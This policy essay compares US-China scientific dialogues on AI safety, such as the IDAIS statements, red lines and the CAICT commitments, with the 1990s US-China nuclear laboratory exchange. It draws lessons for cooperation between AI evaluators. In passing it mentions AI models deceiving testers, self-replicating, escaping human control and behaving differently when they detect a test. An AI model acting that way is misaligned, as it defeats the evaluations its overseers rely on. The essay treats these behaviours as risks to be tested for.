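Chinese experts help write the International AI Safety Report, a long scientific review that takes more work than signing a statement. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and together they had full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The Chinese government could therefore nominate an adviser but not veto a finding.

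China backed this edition, while the United States refused to, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). American scientists advised the authors anyway, which kept a channel open without their government's support.

The report and the dialogues have several people in common. Bengio chairs the report, Russell, Yao and Zhang have advised on it, and all four sat on the steering committee named in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Agreement among these documents is partly the same people repeating their views, so it is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it looks.

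### Ideas that may have reached official texts

Red lines are the easiest idea to trace from the scientists' dialogues to a Chinese laboratory. The scientists published their Beijing list in March 2024, and in July Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed warning lines and red lines for AI. Two of his researchers signed the Venice statement in September. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework, which sets early-warning levels and red lines in seven areas. Five of those areas match the Beijing list: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, AI research without human control, deception and self-replication. Huo, the official from the planning agency's center, then praised the laboratory's approach to safety.

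This does not prove that the dialogue was the source. Western developers had published similar frameworks by then, and any careful list of severe AI risks would include hacking and weapons. The idea came close to official policy but did not clearly become part of it, since the laboratory's framework is guidance for developers, not a regulation.

There is weaker evidence that the dialogues influenced the safety commitments that CAICT promotes among Chinese companies. On July 26, 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CAICT and its partners released a version with new passages on frontier risks and international cooperation (Secrss, 2025). Two CAICT staff members had just signed the scientists' statement. But 22 companies had backed the new version, and CAICT is very unlikely to have rewritten it overnight, so any influence would have come from earlier contacts. Concordia AI adds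 that the new text doesn't define frontier risks and no longer mentions agents.

Similar wording can also mislead. In Venice the scientists called AI safety a "global public good". Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that AI itself should be an international public good, by which he meant helping poorer countries to use it. Xi had called Chinese vaccines a global public good in 2020, so Li may not have taken the phrase from the scientists.

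Organizers of the 2025 conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposes shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognize. This resembles the coordination of standards that the Shanghai signatories wanted, but no public evidence links the two texts. Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying out the plan.

Some claims of influence come only from the organizers, and the privacy of the meetings makes them hard to check. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but no official text seems to confirm it. During the 2025 conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, and groups at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It followed Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal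 who said it. Fourteen months later, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel, but because of those rules, outsiders can't tell whether any of the workshop's ideas reached the negotiators.

China's leaders also hear about these risks from people who did not sign the IDAIS statements. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, had signed none of the four when he warned at the conference that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control.

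### What Chinese participants can say

Chinese scientists can't openly contradict their government on sensitive subjects, and foreign partners have to allow for this when reading a joint statement. The London text deals with attacks by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The signatories made no recommendations about hacking by governments, although the United States and China accuse each other of it. This omission also suited the American side and was probably necessary for a joint text.

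The IDAIS organizers have in effect defended this choice since Venice, where the signatories suggested that states treat AI safety as a separate area for academic and technical cooperation. Chinese participants also sign statements that don't suit their country's companies. In London, Yao and Zhang signed a text that calls testing and delay particularly important for frontier open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest such models and would bear much of the burden.

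Dong, writing from Tsinghua, accepts that politics will affect where countries draw red lines and where test data comes from. She still thinks scientists can decide which abilities need testing, what evidence developers should provide before deployment, and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing the model's weights. Her view seems right for the terms and reporting rules of a test, but it is less convincing for what the test covers, because Chinese and American officials would disagree about whether political content belongs in a safety test.

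### Who takes part

Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier IDAIS statement. Six people signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025, and two of them, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, helped run the organizations behind the series. People who doubt that AI poses extreme risks have little reason to attend. A unanimous statement therefore shows that concerned scientists in both countries can agree, but not how common their views are.

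Nobody listed as working for DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI or Google signed any of the first four statements. But the series has reached new people in China. Eight of the 11 first-time signatories in Shanghai came from Chinese organizations, including two from CAICT.

Three BAAI leaders signed in Beijing and two in Venice, but none signed in Shanghai, four months after the US government put BAAI on its Entity List. The published signatory lists don't show whether the listing was the reason.

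### What a signature costs

Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai), signed the Beijing statement, which included a red line on cyberattacks. In 2026 the company trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit software flaws, and published the weights after briefly delaying release to test its controls.

This doesn't prove that Z.ai crossed the line. The signatories objected to models that carry out seriously harmful attacks by themselves, and a model that finds flaws can also help defenders. But without an agreed test, Zhang's signature gave outsiders no way to judge whether GLM-5.3 was acceptable. American developers face no stricter obligation. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but his signatures don't bind the company.

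The Beijing signatories cited the Cold War as a precedent for coordination, saying that cooperation between scientists and governments then "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The comparison is only partly fair, because the nuclear scientists who later worked together had laboratories and their governments' permission. The Safe AI Forum has since moved toward more practical work, such as the verification paper by Shih and colleagues.

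Scientists in a dialogue could do some of this themselves by attaching to each red line a short protocol that specifies the number of attempts, the scoring rule and how to treat runs in which the model's output suggests it may have detected a test. CAICT and AISI could then try the protocol on the same open-weight model. Evaluators would learn more from a failed trial than from another general statement, though the failure would slightly embarrass the signatories.

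### Access and money

Intermediaries need permission as well as donors. The Safe AI Forum couldn't have held its Shanghai meeting in the same way without two Chinese hosts. Concordia AI works in Beijing and writes with a state-backed laboratory, so it has reason to be tactful about the government and the laboratory's models. The intermediaries also share people. *Safe AI Forum*, a page from the research training program MATS, lists Yawen Duan under Concordia AI and as a senior researcher at the Safe AI Forum.

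American funding also creates a problem because Chinese officials may suspect that donors choose the agenda. Public grant lists help, but they don't show who proposed a meeting's subject.

Despite these pressures, Concordia AI has publicly criticized companies' disclosures under the CAICT commitments as relatively generic and noted that the commitments themselves were vague on frontier risks. This is only modest evidence of independence, because Concordia AI has more freedom to criticize a voluntary scheme than a ministry's decisions.

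Readers can use Concordia AI's test results without first settling whether the organization is independent. It tests many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If it published the model version, settings and number of attempts for each score, AISI could rerun a sample of the tests to check the results.

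## The nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

Starting in 1995, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories compared ways of guarding nuclear material and installed equipment together in a vault near Beijing. This went further than meetings of scientists on AI risk, which mostly produce statements. The exchange collapsed in 1999 amid accusations of spying. An exchange between AI evaluators could fail in the same way, although the two technologies differ in important respects.

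### Who proposed it

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) traces the exchange to July 1994, when Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China in support of arms control. Prindle managed the China programs at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories.

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, answers that "it wasn't quite that simple". He directed Los Alamos, another of the three laboratories, from 1986 to 1997. Senior Chinese weapons officials toured the American laboratories in February 1994, and Hecker visited institutes in China that March. By the end of May his staff had written a paper urging the Energy Department to cooperate. The two accounts are compatible because the scientists proposed cooperation and the State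 Department approved a narrower version.

In January 1995, the directors of Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore made the offer to the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. CAEP accepted that year. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, also joined. A third institute, which had run China's nuclear tests, held informal talks with the Americans, but by June 1998 its superiors had not given it permission to take part.

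Before Hecker's second visit, Yang Fujia, the physicist who had introduced the two sides, wrote to him that there should be "no mixing" of scientific and official roles. Hecker could deal with CAEP directly if he came as a scientist, but as an official he would have to go through the military commission above it.

### What the two sides would discuss

The American government approved every subject in advance, and each side turned down things the other wanted.

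| Subject | What happened |
|---|---|
| Protecting and accounting for nuclear material | approved in 1995; joint demonstration in 1998 |
| Monitoring the nuclear test ban | approved in 1995; modeling of the atmosphere began in 1997, and seismic work never started |
| Export controls | added later; workshop in Beijing in August 1997 |
| Seismic signals from mining | Americans proposed it in 1996; two Chinese institutes declined |
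| Laser fusion and shock-wave physics | Chinese scientists proposed them in 1994; Washington left them out |
| Safety of the weapons themselves | Chinese scientists were interested; Washington left it out |

Under the seismic proposal, both countries would have analyzed tremors from mining so that monitoring stations could distinguish them from a secret nuclear test. CAEP said the work was outside its scope. According to Prindle, the test institute feared that the data might help foreigners work out the power of China's past tests. A distant station records only how strongly the ground shook, but an analyst who knows how the local rock carries waves can use that record to estimate the explosion's power more accurately.

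The institute had grounds for caution. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that American visitors to China's test site had already collected information on the geology and depth of its tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Hecker recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought back pieces of rock from the site in the early 1980s and gave them to his old colleagues to analyze. Three of the five members of a 1990 American delegation worked on foreign intelligence.

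### Controls and costs

Each country paid its own costs, and no money went to China. At the program's peak, American funds covered the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory, six in all.

The controls were heavy for so small a program. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique from Stanford University, describes them. Marco Di Capua, who wrote its chapter on the exchange, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, so he knew the rules well but was also defending his own laboratory's work.

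Officials from six agencies, including the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, reviewed the topics of the exchanges. Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, who couldn't enter areas where classified work took place, except the director's office. Americans going to China received a briefing beforehand and a debriefing afterward. They traveled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. The embassy in Beijing had to approve each trip.

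Hecker thought the bureaucracy was stifling. The laboratories lost touch with the weapons scientists they had met in 1994 because the approved topics were marginal to those scientists' work. Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on guarding nuclear material and related subjects.

The same review group would be hard to assemble today because the White House science office, which belonged to it, is now subject to the congressional limits on bilateral work with China.

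### The vault near Beijing

The exchange's main project was a demonstration of how to protect, control and account for nuclear material. Protection means sensors, barriers and alarms. Control means rules on who may enter and handle the material. Accounting means measuring the material in the vault and comparing the results with the records.

Accounting is the most technical of these tasks because inspectors must measure the plutonium in a sealed can without opening it. Some plutonium atoms split on their own and release several neutrons at once, while most other sources release neutrons one at a time. A coincidence counter detects neutrons that arrive together, and inspectors use the count to estimate the amount of plutonium. Uranium rarely splits by itself, so another type of counter fires neutrons at it to make it split.

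Every measurement has some error, so if the records list 50.0 kilograms and the counters find 49.7, with a standard error of 0.4, the difference means little. A difference of 2 kilograms would justify a search.

According to Prindle, China supplied the room, the nuclear material and the counters, while the Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries first settled the specifications together. The finished system was meant to show Chinese officials how the parts fitted together.

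The demonstration almost certainly took place in July 1998, although Hecker dates it to June. Prindle, writing shortly beforehand, expected it in July, and Johnston and colleagues say it was dedicated on July 21, a few weeks after President Clinton's visit to Beijing.

The two sides also wrote a bilingual primer on the subject, and CAEP scientists were reviewing a glossary of terms in mid-1998. This work was the nuclear security equivalent of a methods exchange on AI testing. After the laboratories stopped, nongovernmental scientists continued the work on terminology. In 2008 the American National Academy of Sciences and a Chinese scientists' group published an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms.

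### The Cox report and the halt

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American companies had helped China's missile program while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. It sent the president a classified report on January 3, 1999, and published a censored version on May 25.

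Some of the conclusions came out in January, before the full report was published, and in February Chinese agencies told the Americans that joint work on monitoring the test ban would have to wait for a better time. They postponed visits, then canceled other activities. On March 6 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and the American government and Congress strongly discouraged further contact.

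The Select Committee alleged in *U.S. National Security* that China had spent 20 years collecting American warhead secrets through espionage, published research and "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists. It listed seven warheads. It also said that CAEP's managers had visited American laboratories at least twice in the mid-to-late 1990s to gather intelligence, and that such visits made it easier to target American scientists.

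The Cox report described one leak during a laboratory exchange. Chinese scientists pressed an American visitor for the solution to a problem related to nuclear weapons. The visitor offered an analogy instead, then saw that they had understood the hint.

Johnston and colleagues replied that the committee had presented no evidence of a pipeline of secrets through the exchange. That goes slightly too far, given the story of the analogy. But the committee named neither the scientist nor the date, so outsiders can't check the story. Nor can they tell whether the incident happened under the program that began in 1995 or during looser contacts in the 1980s, because the committee used the same label for both. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US*, adds that the committee never discussed the controls on the exchange.

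An intelligence panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more measured conclusion in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage and had probably saved time by doing so, but had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. Hecker recounts that the panel also urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts rather than abandon them.

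Two criminal cases from the period are easy to confuse with the exchange. Peter Lee, a former Los Alamos researcher, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing classified information about laser fusion to Chinese scientists during a 1985 visit, a decade before the exchange began. Wen Ho Lee, whom Los Alamos fired in March 1999, was a suspect in the loss of warhead data, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized for the conditions of his detention.

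The theft of warhead secrets is thus well supported, but the public record contains no confirmed loss of classified information through the exchange of 1995 to 1998. The committee kept some of its evidence secret, so such a loss can't be ruled out. The committee was right that the government had never properly weighed the program's risks against its benefits. Such an assessment might also have helped the program's defenders.

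### What China learned without stealing anything

Hecker, who supports the exchange, thinks China's nuclear scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how the American laboratories worked, including how they recruited young scientists, ran a research institution and checked computer codes against experiments. Opponents of the exchange could cite this observation, because such knowledge is unclassified and stays useful longer than a weapon design.

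CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines to the American laboratories, with its own graduate school, large experimental facilities and supercomputers. The exchange contributed little to this, since it dealt with guarding nuclear material. Chinese scientists who had studied or worked in the West brought much of the knowledge home, and the Americans had described their general approach openly.

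AI evaluators face a similar risk. Without seeing any secret tasks, a Chinese visitor to the British institute, AISI, might still learn how it divides its staff, reviews failed runs and decides when a team has tried hard enough. Those practices could improve Chinese testing for years. They would be worth sharing if the aim were better safety tests in China, unless the same staff also helped Chinese companies raise their models' scores.

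The Americans lost access too when the exchange ended. Hecker had seen CAEP's workshops and talked at length with the people who ran them. But the contact had limits even when relations were friendliest. China tested a nuclear device during the week of Hecker's October 1994 visit, and his hosts didn't tell him.

### Why it never fully restarted

By late 2003 relations had improved, and the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, wrote to China offering to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, wanted the letter to say that the past exchange had been legal and mutually beneficial. According to Hecker, Brooks got officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but never to "beneficial", because they still believed the Cox report.

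The wording mattered to Qian personally. Chinese media had repeated the committee's claims, and China's famous weapons scientists felt humiliated when many people in China concluded that they had simply copied the Americans. A similar dispute could follow the American accusation of September 2026 that Chinese companies copied American models. A Chinese institute might refuse to cooperate until Washington withdrew the accusation, which Washington would not do.

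Cooperation resumed in other forms. In 2005 Los Alamos led a second demonstration of security technology at the civilian institute in Beijing. American laboratories also helped China better protect radioactive material at 11 facilities near sites for the 2008 Olympics. A training center for nuclear security opened in Beijing in 2016. Stanford University held workshops where analysts from CAEP's Beijing institute could discuss subjects that the official program no longer covered.

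It is unclear how much of this reached the weapons complex. Hecker says at one point that the Americans don't know, because they lost their direct connection. That is safer to rely on than his later statement that he believes cooperation improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, since CAEP could learn from the civilian institute.

In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the laboratory exchange with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The exchange did not restart. Hecker describes Russian sources that record CAEP's cooperation with Russia's weapons institutes from the early 1990s until at least 2020, mostly on weapons-related science and hardly at all on securing nuclear material. China's weapons scientists therefore still had a foreign partner after the American exchange ended,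 though one less interested in safety.

### The Russian program

American laboratories had a much larger program with Russia at the same time. Scientists from Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart began working together in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up. In 1994 the laboratories extended their work to guarding nuclear material.

| | With China | With Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Main American worry | weak nuclear security, exports to Pakistan and others, the test ban | theft of material, unpaid scientists selling their skills |
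| Money | each side paid its own costs | the United States paid for equipment and for work by Russian institutes |
| Scale | six American full-time posts at the peak | more than $500 million by early 2001 on protecting material, including work arranged between governments |
| Control | officials approved each subject | laboratories had much more freedom at first |
| End | 1999 | most work stopped at the end of 2014 |

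By February 2001, American-funded systems, some only partly finished, protected about a third of the weapons-usable material that the Energy Department considered at risk in Russia (192 of roughly 600 metric tons). The Chinese exchange produced one demonstration room, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Chinese program had far less money and time.

American participants credit friendship as well as funding for the progress of the exchanges. *Side-by-Side as Equals*, a 1996 round table in Los Alamos's own magazine, *Los Alamos Science*, attributes that progress to personal ties and trust between scientists. Some of those ties dated from the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured the other's nuclear explosion.

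Trust alone can't explain the success of the American exchange with Russian nuclear institutes. The institutes struggled to pay their staff in the 1990s, so American contracts gave them a strong reason to continue. Members of Congress could also see stolen Russian plutonium as a direct threat to American cities. No comparable fear sustained the Chinese exchange, which had few defenders when the accusations came.

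The balance of knowledge also differed. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Hecker describes the Russians as peers, while Chinese scientists had more to learn from an exchange, which made Washington more suspicious of it.

Even the Russian program, despite shared technical interests and 20 years of personal ties, ended when political relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea.

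### Locks on a rival's weapons

Techniques for making a nuclear weapon itself safer are harder to share than those for guarding a vault. The best example is the permissive action link, a lock built into the weapon that prevents it from being armed without the right code.

The United States began fitting these locks to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech. His general description was enough for Soviet engineers to work out their own version, and it revealed nothing useful about American warheads.

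China asked for help with the same technology when Agnew visited its test site. He passed the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Their argument looks weak because the treaty bans such assistance only to countries without nuclear weapons, and China already had them. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle. Agnew thought the refusal was shortsighted. By 1994 Hecker's staff suspected that Russia had helped China instead.

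Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that whether a state shares safety technology with a rival depends partly on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple technique by explaining the general principle, without revealing how its own weapons work. A complex technique requires engineers from both sides to work together for a long time, because much of the skill is hard to write down, and they may expose details of their weapons in the process. Governments allow that only when the engineers have built up considerable trust.

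Warhead locks became more sensitive to share as their design changed. Early versions were fairly simple additions to a weapon. Designers later placed them deep inside the warhead, so that a thief couldn't bypass the locks without disabling the weapon. An American engineer helping to install such a lock would need to know the Chinese warhead's design, and the engineer's advice might reveal something about American warheads.

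Evaluation methods can be sorted the same way. A rival can adopt the rule "count a crashed run as a failure" just by reading it. Elicitation is closer to the later locks. To help a Chinese team get a higher score from its model, an engineer would have to read the model's failed attempts, see its tools and suggest changes based on experience with other models. Both sides would reveal a good deal about their best systems.

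Ding's distinction also has a limit. A speech was enough for the Soviet Union because it had its own reasons to install locks. Explaining a rule for counting attempts won't persuade an institute to follow it if honest counting would embarrass a national champion.

### How far the comparison holds for AI evaluators

The nuclear exchange took place between state laboratories, and each government owned the information at stake and could decide what to release. American AI companies own their models, so CAISI and AISI can't decide alone what to pass to China. However, evaluators hold fewer of the most sensitive secrets than the staff at Los Alamos, who knew how to design a warhead. AISI staff do not possess the weights of the closed models they test, though they do know how those models' safeguards fail, which could be just as sensitive for a few months.

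The accounting in the Beijing vault depended on plutonium staying almost the same for decades and on any theft leaving less of it in the can. Copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, so measuring what remains cannot reveal a theft. Hacking tasks also become outdated quickly, so an AI exchange would need to meet regularly to revise them, whereas the vault could go on using the same counters.

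Advocates of the analogy are most likely to overstate the contrast between the cases when they discuss shared interest. Both governments wanted to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but that agreement took work. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they saw it as a foreign problem, and he needed several visits and workshops to change their minds. Early disagreement over AI risks therefore need not rule out cooperation. But some of the AI disagreements go deeper, and more meetings won't persuade an American evaluator that criticizing the Chinese government is a safety failure. Deception of testers is a more promising topic for cooperation, since official Chinese guidance and American developers already describe it as a problem.

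The best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, a far smaller gap than CAEP faced in nuclear weapons in 1994. In that respect, AI evaluators resemble the American and Russian nuclear scientists more than the American and Chinese ones. With a smaller gap, each side has less to learn from the other's ordinary methods, but any remaining secret is more valuable.

The nuclear exchanges are hardest to compare with AI evaluation when it comes to separating safety work from dangerous work. A scientist can build a better alarm for a plutonium vault without knowing anything about bombs. Much of AI evaluation is harder to separate, because a test of hacking ability has to make the model hack. The parts that can be separated are definitions, error estimates and records of what the testers did, which resemble the accounting of plutonium in a vault.

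The records of mining tremors contained no weapons data, but China's test institute still saw that they could help foreigners reinterpret measurements they already had. A table showing which of 200 published tasks an unreleased model solved poses a similar risk, because a rival that had run its own models on the same tasks could work out which skills the other side was ahead in.
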